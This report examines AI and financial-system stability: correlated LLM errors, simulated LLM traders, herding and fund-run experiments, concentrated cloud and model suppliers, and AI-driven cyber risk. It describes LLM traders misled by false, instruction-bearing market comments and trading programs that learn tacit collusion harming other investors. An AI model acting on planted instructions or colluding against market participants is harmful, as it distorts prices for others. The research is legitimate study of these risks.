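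More recent tests had similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine LLMs, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. This count is better evidence about systemic risk than any figure for pairs because it measures joint failures directly. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five models were worth about 1.6 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

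Part of this agreement may arise because some questions are harder than others. Two students who both fail the hardest questions in an exam will make similar mistakes even if neither copied. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, accounted for this by estimating a difficulty for every question and an ability for every model. Much of the apparent correlation then disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

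The correction can also hide real monoculture. It estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the question counts as hard. When Jo and colleagues compared only OpenAI's models, the models' errors seemed unrelated, and the correlation appeared once other developers' models were added. In the dataset of mostly open models, the models fell into groups that matched their developers more closely than their strengths. Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture exists in that dataset, but could not tell either way for the other one.

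For systemic risk, the cause of the agreement matters less than its size. The correlation r has the same effect on the variance of an average whether it comes from shared training data or from a case that is hard for both models. The cause does affect the remedy, because buying from a second supplier might help with shared training but would not help with a case that is hard for every model.

### LLM traders in a simulated market

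Exam questions can reveal errors that models share, but not how those errors would affect prices. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied this with simulated LLM traders in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. The researchers included Andrew Lo, who had investigated the losses of 2007.

They split each trader's order into two parts:

order = λ × (true value − price) + remainder.

The first part pushes the price towards the asset's true value, and λ measures how strongly. The remainder is everything else that affects the order, such as recent trends or the opinions of analysts. Remainders combine in the same way as the lenders' errors, so if they have correlation r and variance s², a variance of r × s² remains even in a very large market.

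To measure r, Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs the same 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between value and price, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged five answers per model in each scenario, removed the part that the gap explained, and compared what was left for all 21 pairs of models. The remainders had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging an unlimited number of models would still leave 0.010. That implies a correlation of nearly 0.5, so even an unlimited number of such models would reduce the variance only about as much as two independent ones.

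More capable models had more similar remainders. This held for both measures of general capability, an exam called MMLU-Pro and a ranking based on users' votes. Pairs of models from the same company were not significantly more alike than other pairs.

The p-values of 0.001 or less make the result look more solid than it is. Each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model affects six data points. With so few pairs, the test could easily have missed an effect of sharing a company. Kim and colleagues did find a small one among some 60,000 pairs. Ross and colleagues report seven models in their main text but list eight in their appendix. One of the listed models, GPT-5.4-nano, ranks third by users' votes and second from last on the exam, so the two measures don't always agree on which models are capable.

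A higher correlation also need not mean more risk. If better models raise r from 0.4 to 0.6 but halve s², the remaining variance falls by a quarter. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability can affect both r and s², but their regressions test only the correlation.

In the next experiment, LLMs traded one asset in a simulated market for 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 about a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two thirds. The other traders placed random orders, and the price moved in proportion to the difference between buying and selling. As LLMs replaced the random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. When all the traders were LLMs, the average gap between price and true value was about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which traded hardest on any gap, and about 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the study and the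 most cautious. Similar behaviour helped here because the traders had sound information and all pushed the price in the right direction.

In the last experiment, every trader also received eight market comments each round. When the comments were neutral and mixed, the LLMs still did better than random traders. In the other version, all eight comments falsely claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and told traders to use a lower figure. The price error then grew with the share of LLMs, reaching five to seven times the error in a market of random traders. Every order had pushed the price the right way with neutral comments, but with the false ones only 68% of Gemini's orders did, along with 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42% of Sonnet's.

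This shows that LLM traders can go from stabilising a market to destabilising it when they all trust the same bad source. It is much less clear how often that would happen outside the laboratory. The comments were unanimous, never stopped, and included an instruction. A trader who believed them would have valued the asset below 100 when it was worth 120, and sold. The experiment had no human traders, so it did not test whether people would have resisted the same campaign. The random traders could not be misled because they did not read anything.

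Ross and colleagues ran each version of this experiment only three times, and the earlier one five times. They list the single asset and the simplified trading as limitations. Each simulated market contained random traders and copies of only one LLM, so the experiments did not test whether a mix of different LLMs would have been safer, or whether the similarity between capable models from different companies would have caused the same damage.

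### The argument in four steps

The argument that monoculture makes the financial system less stable has four premises:

1. Firms use similar models.
2. Similar models make the same errors.
3. Firms whose models make the same errors take the same actions.
4. The system cannot absorb those actions.

Competition gives firms a reason to avoid similar models because, as Hedden and Raghavan point out, a firm profits from information its rivals lack. Many lenders also fit credit models to their own customers, who differ from bank to bank. But the funds of 2007 also faced competition and still ended up in the same trades. Adoption surveys count the firms that use AI but rarely report which model makes which decision, so nobody can yet measure the overlap. The surveys may also miss customers who take advice from AI. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) considers millions of AI advisers, built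 on the same few models, that might all tell their clients to sell.

Evidence that similar models make the same errors is strong for LLMs, but it comes mainly from exams and grading tasks, not loans or trades. People make shared errors too. Hedden and Raghavan cite hiring managers who overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. The relevant comparison is between an LLM and the people or older models it would replace, and the finance experiments have not made it. Tests in calm conditions could also understate the problem. Qiu and Han (2026), as summarised in *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026), argue that AI traders with similar internal representations of the market can seem to disagree in quiet times and then converge under stress.

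Firms whose models make the same errors may still act differently, because they have different holdings, risk limits and customers, and often a person must approve the decision. A wrong forecast might lead one fund to sell but only stop another from buying. The simulation by Ross and colleagues left out most of these differences. Its traders began with the same cash and holdings, which was the main source of the remaining similarity in behaviour between different LLMs in the market.

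Incentives may not be enough to make LLMs act differently from one another. In experiments by Ballestero and colleagues (2026), reviewed in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), LLMs kept making similar choices even when the rewards favoured different ones, while people varied theirs. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also points to field evidence of monoculture in cryptocurrency trading after traders gained access to generative AI. But these results are early, and the experiments used simple games that did not include risk managers.

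The premise that the system cannot absorb joint actions has the least support, since a mistaken price gives other traders a reason to take the opposite side. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulated a freight market in which prices and capacity responded to the actions of LLM customers. The customers began in extreme consensus, but how long it lasted depended on the market's rules, not the mix of models. Similarly, prices largely recovered within four days in August 2007.

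But lenders might not have let a fund with 8 to 1 leverage wait for that recovery once it had lost more than a quarter of its capital. The simulated traders in Ross and colleagues' market had cash and shares but no lenders who could force them to sell, so the experiment can't show whether LLMs making the same error together would set off a fire sale.

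## How AI agents behave in herds, runs and markets

Investors can act alike without using the same model. In herding, they copy other people's trades because those people seem to know something. In a run, they withdraw their money from a fund or bank because they expect everyone else to do so. Economists have long studied both with human volunteers, and some have now repeated the experiments with AI agents.

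### When it pays to follow the crowd

Suppose that an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and trades at a fixed price of 50. Investors trade one after another. Each has a private tip that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier investors did but not what their tips were. The first two buy. The third investor's tip is that the asset is worthless. Each purchase multiplies the odds of a value of 100 by 7/3, and the bad tip divides them by 7/3, so the odds are

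(7/3) × (7/3) ÷ (7/3) = 7 to 3, or 70%.

The third investor should therefore ignore the tip and buy. The fourth learns nothing from that purchase, since the third would have bought with either tip, and so faces the same odds and buys too. A thousand purchases could then rest on two tips. A herd starts once purchases outnumber sales by two, or the reverse, and the chance that it goes the wrong way is

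0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) = 16%.

Herding is less attractive when prices adjust to trades. If a market maker raises the price after each purchase, it would be about 84 by the third investor's turn. That investor values the asset at 70, and so sells. But herding can become profitable again if the price adjusts too slowly, for example because the market maker suspects that most orders carry no information.

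In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) gave this kind of task to four LLMs: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. They copied a 2009 experiment in which Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino tested 32 finance professionals in London. In one version, the price reacted fully to each trade, so herding was never profitable. In the other, the price reacted slowly.

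| | Professionals, full reaction | LLMs, full reaction | Professionals, slow reaction | LLMs, slow reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Followed one signal and did not trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Did not trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |

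In both versions, the LLMs relied on their own signals more than the professionals did. They ignored their signals in 9% of decisions, and all of those trades went against the crowd.

However, part of this independence came from a mistake. In the slow version, the LLMs never herded, though it would have been profitable in 37% of their decisions. In one round, the price was about 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 30 if the signal was bad, which is correct for someone who has seen only the signal, and chose to sell. Hansen and Lee calculate that the earlier trades raised this value to 83, so buying was the profitable choice. Better reasoning could therefore lead to more herding.

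Hansen and Lee told the LLMs when herding would be profitable. The LLMs then herded in 47% of decisions in the slow version of the experiment, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money. A firm that tuned an LLM for profit would probably push it towards herding too. Such herding can move prices towards an asset's true value faster, but it also keeps private information out of the market, and prices can reverse sharply when new information arrives.

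The LLMs also did badly when Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad. A quarter of all decisions were exactly backwards, all of them made by Claude 3.5, and Llama 3 began to make the same trade whatever the signal. Hansen and Lee take this as a warning about shocks in which a familiar signal changes its meaning. Claude 3.7, which they considered the most advanced of the four models, did about as well with reversed colours as with normal ones, so newer models may not have this weakness.

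### A run as a game

A herd depends on what other people know, whereas a run can happen when everybody has the same information. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper, studied runs on a mutual fund with 50 investors, who each own a share worth 1 today. Thirty of them can redeem (cash in) their shares, and the other 20 always stay. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it sells in a hurry. What is left grows by a factor of 2θ, where θ is a number up to 1 that measures how good the fund's investments are. If W other investors redeem, one who stays receives

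2θ × (50 − 1.25 × W) / (50 − W).

An investor who redeems always gets 1.

| Strength of investments, θ | Payoff from staying if nobody else redeems | If 20 others redeem | If all 29 others redeem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.05 |

At 0.45 everyone should redeem, and at 0.80 everyone should stay, whatever the others do. At 0.60 staying is better if fewer than 20 of the others redeem, and redeeming is better if more do. Everyone staying and everyone redeeming are therefore both stable outcomes, and each happens if investors expect it. With these numbers, both outcomes are stable between 0.5 and about 0.76.

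A run in that range leaves everyone worse off. Without a run, each investor gets 1.20. If all 30 redeem at 0.60, they get 1 each and the 20 who cannot leave get 0.75 each, so the total falls from 60 to 45.

Theory doesn't predict which outcome will happen in the middle range when everyone knows θ exactly, but it does when each investor sees only a private, slightly wrong estimate of θ. An investor whose estimate is exactly at the point where people switch from staying to redeeming cannot tell whether the other estimates are mostly higher or mostly lower, so any number of redemptions from 0 to 29 is equally likely. The switching point is the θ at which staying pays 1 on average over those 30 cases, about 0.57.

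### What AI investors did in the run game

Anand and colleagues replaced the 30 active investors with two kinds of AI. One was Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. The other was DeepSeek's R1, an LLM that read a description of the game and reasoned about it. They also ran a version with default risk, in which the fund either doubles its remaining money, with probability θ, or pays nothing to those who stayed. The average return is the same as without default risk, so investors who care only about the average should not change their behaviour.

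| θ | Theory, if all know θ | Q-learning | Q-learning with default risk | LLM, with or without default risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | All redeem | All redeem | All redeem | All redeem |
| 0.5 to 0.56 | All or none | All redeem | All redeem | Some redeem |
| 0.56 to 0.76 | All or none | None redeem | Nearly all redeem | Some redeem, fewer as θ rises |
| 0.76 to 0.85 | None redeem | None redeem | Nearly all redeem | None redeem |
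| Well above 0.85 | None redeem | None redeem | Few or none redeem | None redeem |

Without default risk, the Q-learning programs behaved as if each of the others were equally likely to redeem or stay, and they switched together from redeeming to staying at 0.56. With default risk, they kept redeeming up to about 0.85, well past the point where staying is better even if everyone else redeems.

The cause was the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. After each round, a program replaced its estimate of an action's value with 90% of the old estimate plus 10% of the latest payoff. At θ = 0.85, staying pays 1.7 on average if everyone stays. A program that has learned this correctly lowers its estimate to 1.53 after one default and to 0.90 after six in a row. Redeeming always pays 1, so the program then starts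 to redeem. From then on it stays only in random experiments, which became rare as training went on, so an estimate that is too low can last. If the estimate is too high, the program keeps staying and the payoffs correct it.

At θ = 0.85, the chance of six defaults in a row is only about 1 in 88,000. But training lasted 500,000 rounds spread over 25 values of θ, so each value came up about 20,000 times, and looser clusters of defaults could do the same damage. Each program that left also lowered the payoff for those that stayed.

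Other versions of the game support this explanation. At θ = 0.80, the programs first learned to stay and later drifted back to redeeming, and they did so sooner if they gave recent payoffs more weight. When a defaulting fund repaid 0.75 instead of nothing and the average return stayed the same, the switching point fell by about 0.2.

The result also depends on the programs eventually experimenting only rarely. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that programs that kept experimenting would estimate the payoffs more accurately, but they consider this unrealistic because training is costly. That is a fair point about programs that learn with real money, but it is weaker when a firm trains its program in a simulator, where a bad experiment wastes only computing time.

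The LLM investors were almost unaffected by default risk because they compared average payoffs. They calculated almost perfectly how many others would have to redeem before staying became the worse choice. In the middle range they still split, although all 30 were copies of one model with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. Anand and colleagues used another LLM to sort the written reasoning. Some copies assumed that the others would settle on the outcome that is best for everyone, and stayed. Others assumed that the rest would play safe, or that each was equally likely to stay or redeem, and redeemed. Tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to change which line of reasoning a copy followed.

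Anand and colleagues treat this unpredictability as a risk to stability, and it could be one for a fund manager who has to decide how much cash to hold. But a split does less harm than a full run. If 15 of the 30 redeem at θ = 0.60, those who stay get 1.07, more than they would have got by redeeming.

When the LLMs received private estimates of θ instead, they all reasoned in the same way, redeeming if their estimate was below a threshold. But their estimates differed, so they did not always take the same action. At θ = 0.55, with estimates that could be off by up to 0.05, 16 of the 30 redeemed and 14 stayed. That is somewhat fewer redemptions than the average of about 22 that theory predicts. The ECB's summary of the research, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), overstates the working paper's result by saying that this shared reasoning led the LLMs to take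 the same action.

The LLMs may also have recognised the problem from economics texts. In their reasoning, they sometimes called it a "global game", the textbook name for this set-up. The instructions gave them the exact distribution of errors in the estimates, which investors in a real run don't know. Anand and colleagues expect more disagreement if the instructions leave this out.

### Why crises could become more sudden

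Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI will make the switch from calm to crisis more abrupt, because it processes information better, draws on common data and reacts faster. An investor facing a shock has two basic choices, to run or to stay, and an AI can decide in minutes where people might have taken days.

The run game shows how better information could do this. Suppose that private estimates of θ are off by at most η. When θ is within η of the switching point, the share of investors who redeem is

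(0.57 − θ + η) / (2η).

If η is 0.05 and θ falls from 0.58 to 0.56, redemptions rise from 42% to 62%. If η is 0.01, the same fall raises them from 9% to 100%. The switching point is the same in both cases, so more precise estimates do not make runs on weak funds more common. A fund at 0.60 would lose about a fifth of its active investors when η is 0.05 and none when it is 0.01. But more precise estimates also remove the early, partial withdrawals that could have warned the manager. Both kinds of AI in the ECB experiments switched sharply when η was 0.01.

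Speed can also move the switching point. If faster redemptions forced the fund to sell assets worth 1.35, instead of 1.25, for each 1 it paid out, the switching point would rise from 0.57 to 0.61. A fund at 0.59 would then go from safe to facing a run, even though its investments had not changed. Nobody has measured how much AI would add to the cost of hurried sales, so the size of this shift is unknown.

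The argument also assumes that AI systems choose to run. An AI that correctly judged a fund to be sound could decide just as quickly to stay. In the middle range, though, the right choice depends on what the others do, so even a perfect judgement of the fund's investments is not enough to determine it.

### Trading programs that learn not to compete

AI agents can also coordinate in ways that benefit them and harm everybody else. Suppose two trading firms both learn that an asset is worth 12 more than its price, and that each unit they buy raises the price by 1. If they compete, each buys 4 units. The price rises by 8, each unit earns 4, and each firm makes 16. If they hold back and each buy 3 units, the price rises by 6 and each firm makes 18.

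Holding back is hard to sustain, because a firm that secretly buys 4.5 units makes 20.25 instead of 18, while its rival makes 13.5. But if the rival responds by buying 4 units in each of the next two rounds, the cheating firm makes 16 a round instead of 18, losing 4 in total after gaining 2.25. Firms that meet repeatedly can therefore limit competition without any agreement, as long as each expects the other to retaliate.

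Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that trading programs can learn to collude by themselves. They simulated informed traders that used reinforcement learning and did not communicate, yet earned more than competition would allow. This happened in two ways. When random trading is low and many investors don't react to information, the programs learn to retaliate much as the two firms do. In other conditions they over-prune, dropping strategies too soon after bad luck. For example, a program that trades aggressively and loses because of somebody else's random order may never trade aggressively again. This resembles the hot stove effect, but it raises the programs' profits, whereas the programs in the run game hurt themselves.

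Collusion makes prices less informative. The price in the example rises by 6 of the 12 it should, when competition would have raised it by 8. It can also reduce liquidity, meaning how easily others can trade without moving the price. The reason is easiest to see in a standard model by Albert Kyle, where a market maker sees only the total of all orders and has to guess how much of it comes from informed traders. With n informed traders who compete, price impact is proportional to

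√n / (n + 1),

and if they act as one it is proportional to 1/2, whatever n is. For ten traders that is 0.29 against 0.50. Informed traders who hold back place smaller orders, so each unit the market maker sees is stronger evidence about the asset's value and moves the price further. A pension fund that sold shares only because it needed cash would push the price down about 74% more than if the traders competed. In a fire sale, a rise in price impact of that size could make the difference between a cascade that fades and one that grows.

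These figures are for perfect collusion, and learned collusion is often weaker. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studied two programs that set the prices of competing products. The programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, but only 36% of simulations produced retaliation strong enough to make cheating unprofitable.

There is also disagreement about what counts as collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there can be no collusion without agreement or intent. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) requires enforcement, meaning that reduced competition counts as collusion only if rivals respond when one trader trades more aggressively. By that standard, over-pruning would not qualify. The distinction could decide whether a firm has broken the law, but it matters less for systemic risk,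 since outsiders face less informative prices in both cases. It also affects the remedy, because more experimentation in training might cure over-pruning but could give programs a better chance to learn to retaliate.

LLMs may be able to do the same. Anand and colleagues cite work by Fish and others (2024) in which LLMs that set prices for competing firms learned to collude.

### Do LLMs act alike or not?

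These results seem to conflict with the evidence on shared models. Ross and colleagues found that different LLMs' orders had similar remainders, while Hansen and Lee found little herding, and in the ECB experiments even identical copies of an LLM disagreed. But the experiments gave the LLMs different tasks and information, and measured different things.

| Experiment | Information | Measure | Result |
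|---|---|---|---|
| Seven LLMs place orders for an asset | The same for all | Similarity of orders after removing the effect of the asset's true value | Alike, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 |
| Four LLMs in the herding test | A private signal for each trader, plus past trades | How often traders ignore their own signal | Rarely, unless told that it pays |
| Copies of one LLM in the run game | The same for all | Share who redeem | Split in the middle range, alike outside it |
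| The same run game with private estimates | Different for each investor | Share who redeem, and the reasoning | Same reasoning, different actions |

LLMs seem to act alike when they have the same information and the task has a best answer, or at least a usual way of weighing the evidence. They make different choices when the answer depends on what the others will do and the instructions don't help them predict that.

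LLMs can trade alike even when they rarely herd. Suppose that 30 LLM traders each follow a signal that is right 70% of the time. If the signals are independent, about 21 of them trade in the right direction, and the other nine partly offset their orders. If all 30 take the same signal from one news report, they all trade in the same direction, and 30% of the time they are all wrong. Neither case is herding by Hansen and Lee's definition, because every trader followed its own signal. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that their definition is narrower than the concern about shared models.

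Where the LLMs get their information may therefore matter as much for systemic risk as how they reason. Banks and funds have some private information, such as their own customers' orders, but much of what an LLM would read during a crisis is public.

### How far the simulations carry over

Human traders in laboratory markets often push prices far above what an asset will pay out, but LLMs mostly don't. Hansen and Lee describe experiments by Henning and colleagues (2025) in which LLM traders kept prices close to the true value. Those LLMs had full information about expected dividends and interest rates, so they could calculate the value directly. Nobody can do that for young technology companies, where bubbles tend to form, so the result may not mean that AI will make bubbles rarer.

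LLMs are also poor stand-ins for people. Hansen and Lee told some of their LLM traders to act as typical humans, partly driven by greed and fear. In the version where herding is never profitable, these traders followed their signals 90% of the time, compared with 59% for LLMs told to be perfectly rational and 46% for the real professionals. A simulated market made up only of LLMs therefore can't show what happens when people panic and LLMs respond. The evidence is mixed, however. Anand and colleagues cite Gao and others (2024), who found that varied LLM investors produced price movements like those of real markets.

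LLMs also don't respond to money the way people do. Hansen and Lee's LLM traders behaved much the same whether the play money was worthless or worth a million pounds a unit. In a real firm, lenders and risk limits would put pressure on traders by forcing sales, but these experiments included neither.

The models are also old. Developers have since replaced the models in Hansen and Lee's September 2025 paper several times, and the DeepSeek model dates from May 2025. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes like the one over reversed colours. They would also be more likely to notice when earlier trades carry information, so they could herd where the older models did not.

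The importance of these results today depends on how many such agents trade, and only 5% of the managers in Mercer's survey had given AI any autonomy over investment recommendations or trades. Traders interviewed in November for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) thought that agents would not replace them soon, because of the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, though their own jobs are at stake.

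The ECB summary puts the share much higher, with algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounting for 60–70% of share trading in the US and other large markets. This probably includes a great deal of trading that follows coded rules, so it doesn't measure how much trading is done by programs that learn by trial and error, as the Q-learning programs did.

In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched *Project Logos* with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will compare LLM portfolio managers with managers that follow fixed rules in a simulated market. BIS plans to study how the LLMs interpret information and respond to constraints, what makes their decisions more or less correlated, whether they amplify stress, and whether interventions can change their behaviour. It had published no results by early December 2026. The plans don't mention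 human traders, so the project may not show how LLMs and people would affect one another in a crisis.

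## Dependence on the same cloud, software and model suppliers

Firms' AI systems can also fail together because a shared supplier has an outage or a security breach. This differs from algorithmic monoculture, in which the models keep running but make the same mistakes. Suppose ten banks use ten unrelated credit models, all running in one company's data centre. A power cut there would stop all ten, even if the models disagreed about every borrower. If the banks instead ran copies of one model on their own machines, they would misjudge the same borrowers, but no single power cut would stop them all. Banks that rent the same LLM from its developer over the internet face both risks.

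A critical third party is an outside supplier on which so many institutions depend that its failure could disrupt the whole sector. Its failure is a common shock that extra capital does little to absorb.

### When a backup supplier is no backup

Substitutability is how easily customers can replace a supplier before its absence does serious harm. It depends as much on the job the supplier's product does as on the number of suppliers. If a bank loses the LLM that drafts its credit memos, staff can write them for a few weeks, but losing the system that approves card payments does serious harm within minutes. Connecting to a different LLM may take only a small change in code, but the bank still has to check that the new model works as well as the old one. Analysts quoted in *Microsoft restores service to Outlook and Teams after global outage* (2026) doubt that outages drive many customers to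 rivals, because replacing tools built into daily work costs so much.

A second supplier is useful only if it keeps working when the first one fails. As with the ten models that shared a data feed, a small common cause can undo most of the protection. Suppose two suppliers are each down 0.1% of the time, or about 8.8 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for about 32 seconds a year. If both use the same data centre, and that data centre causes a tenth of each supplier's downtime, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year.

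In June 2025 a faulty new feature disrupted Google Cloud for about seven hours. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, the failure also hit OpenAI and Cloudflare, which many websites use to deliver and protect their pages. A bank that used an OpenAI model with a Google model as backup might have lost both. Systems restarting at the same time overloaded the infrastructure they shared, which slowed recovery.

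Banks may not know that they depend on the same suppliers. EU financial firms have to keep a register of their technology contracts, but the European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) warns that the registers may miss suppliers further down the chain and that some firms are exempt from keeping one.

### How few suppliers there are

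In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, the top three cloud suppliers received 73% of firms' mentions of cloud suppliers, and the top three AI model suppliers received 44% of mentions of model suppliers. Outside suppliers provided about a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The shares of mentions don't measure spending or importance, and the survey is two years old. The 44% covers every kind of model, so it probably understates how concentrated the supply of LLMs is.

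Only Google, Microsoft and Amazon can handle the volume of data that large British businesses need, according to Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in AFP's *UK power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupts Revolut banking* (2026). The choice can be even narrower for the most advanced AI. In mid-2026 the European Systemic Risk Board counted only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had publicly announced models with advanced cybersecurity abilities. Of the leading AI providers that finance uses, only Mistral, in France, was based in the EU.

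### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for intruders. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not restart properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Six days later about 97% were back online, according to CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz.

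The European Systemic Risk Board cites estimates that the failure cost the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, more than $5 billion. The insurer Parametrix estimated the banks' share at about $1.15 billion. Share trading continued on the London Stock Exchange, but the exchange temporarily lost its service for publishing company announcements.

The CrowdStrike software that failed was meant to prevent accidents, like the safety device that blocked the coolant at the Fermi reactor. CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by sending the update to 1% of the machines first. About 80,000 would have crashed, and it could then have stopped the rollout.

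### The cloud outages of autumn 2026

On 20 October 2026, just after 7 a.m., a power failure hit a Google data centre in London. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* reports that customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card, withdraw cash or transfer money for several hours. Some Lloyds and HSBC customers could not log in. ITPro puts the outage at roughly eight hours, while AFP reported that most services were back after six.

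The banks' customers could not access their money during the outage, but the money was not lost. Revolut said funds and data were safe. Neither source gives an estimate of what the outage cost the banks.

The power failure affected one of Google's three London zones. Cloud companies divide their regions into zones so that customers can keep a working copy of a service in another zone. ITPro's account appeared before Google published its full analysis, so it is unclear whether the affected banks lacked such copies or the copies also failed.

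In November a fault in Microsoft's e-mail and scheduling systems lasted more than 24 hours and affected firms from Australia to the United States. One Taiwanese financial company cancelled a bond transaction, and another confirmed its trades by fax, which was slow but did not depend on Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic also had trouble with the software that connects their products to Microsoft's. Organisations that ran Microsoft's software on their own servers were partly spared. An analyst at the rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated insured losses across all industries at $300 million to $500 million.

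### The suspension of two AI models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order covered foreign persons anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the company took its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline the same day. Anthropic suspended them for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. The government did not publish the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive* (2026) relied on Anthropic's description of it.

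The Commerce Department authorised release to certain trusted partners, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June after 18 days, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

For banks, the clearest loss was in security work. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had been giving selected technology companies, financial institutions and governments early access to its most capable models so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The European Systemic Risk Board says the suspension "effectively halted" the programme, but does not estimate the cost.

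One way to judge the loss is by how much of the defenders' head start it used up. The Bank of England cites evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may trail the best closed models by only four to eight months. Defenders with early access would have roughly that long before attackers could get similar tools. An 18-day gap in access would use up about 7% to 15% of that time. OpenAI ran a similar programme, so some defenders could have continued their work there.

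The suspension did little visible damage to everyday banking, probably because banks still gave AI so little authority. The same order could do far more harm if AI agents were approving payments at hundreds of banks. Spare data centres would not help, because the cause would be a legal order. A second AI company would help only if the government did not restrict it too, so two American suppliers may share this risk even if they share no equipment.

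### One flaw in many firms

Banks share software as well as suppliers, so a flaw in a widely used program affects every bank that runs it. On 25 June 2026, the European Systemic Risk Board (2026) issued a warning that advanced AI models make it more likely that attackers will exploit such a flaw at many institutions at once. The Board had just raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" (*Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026).

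The warning rests largely on how quickly AI can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In the past, specialists rarely found serious flaws. When they did, they usually told the software's maker privately and allowed about 90 days for a fix (a patch) before making the flaw public. Experts then still needed days or weeks to build a working attack. The Board says that AI can now do this in minutes or hours.

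When attackers need less time to prepare, more firms are exposed at once. Suppose 60 banks run the same program. When a patch comes out, two banks install it each day, so all are safe after 30 days. If attackers need 20 days to prepare, 20 banks are still exposed when the attack begins. If they need only one day, 58 banks are exposed. The Board adds that AI lowers the cost of an attack, so more people can afford to attack many targets.

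How far AI can do this against real banks is less certain. The Board cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the latest models completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, up from an average of 34% for models released in late 2025. But the Bank of England points out that the simulated networks were small and had nobody defending them, so success there does not prove that AI can reliably break into a well-defended bank. These tests date from spring 2026, and in November the Bank of England reported that AI capabilities had kept growing, especially those of agents and open-weight models.

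The Board acknowledges that cyberattacks on finance have mostly hurt one institution at a time. Two large thefts in autumn 2026 seem to fit that pattern. Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and that the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa lost around €100 million.

### Finding flaws first, and fixing them too fast

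Defenders can use the same AI models to find flaws before attackers do. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, according to the Bank of England. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in a single month, about 20 times its normal rate. When a supplier fixes a flaw in shared software, the patch protects every bank that installs it.

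After a possible flaw is found, people must still check that it is real, work out which systems it affects, and write, test and install a patch. Anthropic had reported only 1,596 of its 23,019 candidate flaws to the software's maintainers. The European Systemic Risk Board expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but expects attackers to have the advantage for the next few years.

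Hurrying adds a risk of its own, because a patch can break the system it is meant to protect. Let d be the number of days that testing takes and h the chance each day that an attacker gets in through the flaw. Let r be the chance that an untested patch causes an outage, and t the chance that a tested one does. If an attack and an outage would do equal damage, a bank should test first only when

d × h < r − t.

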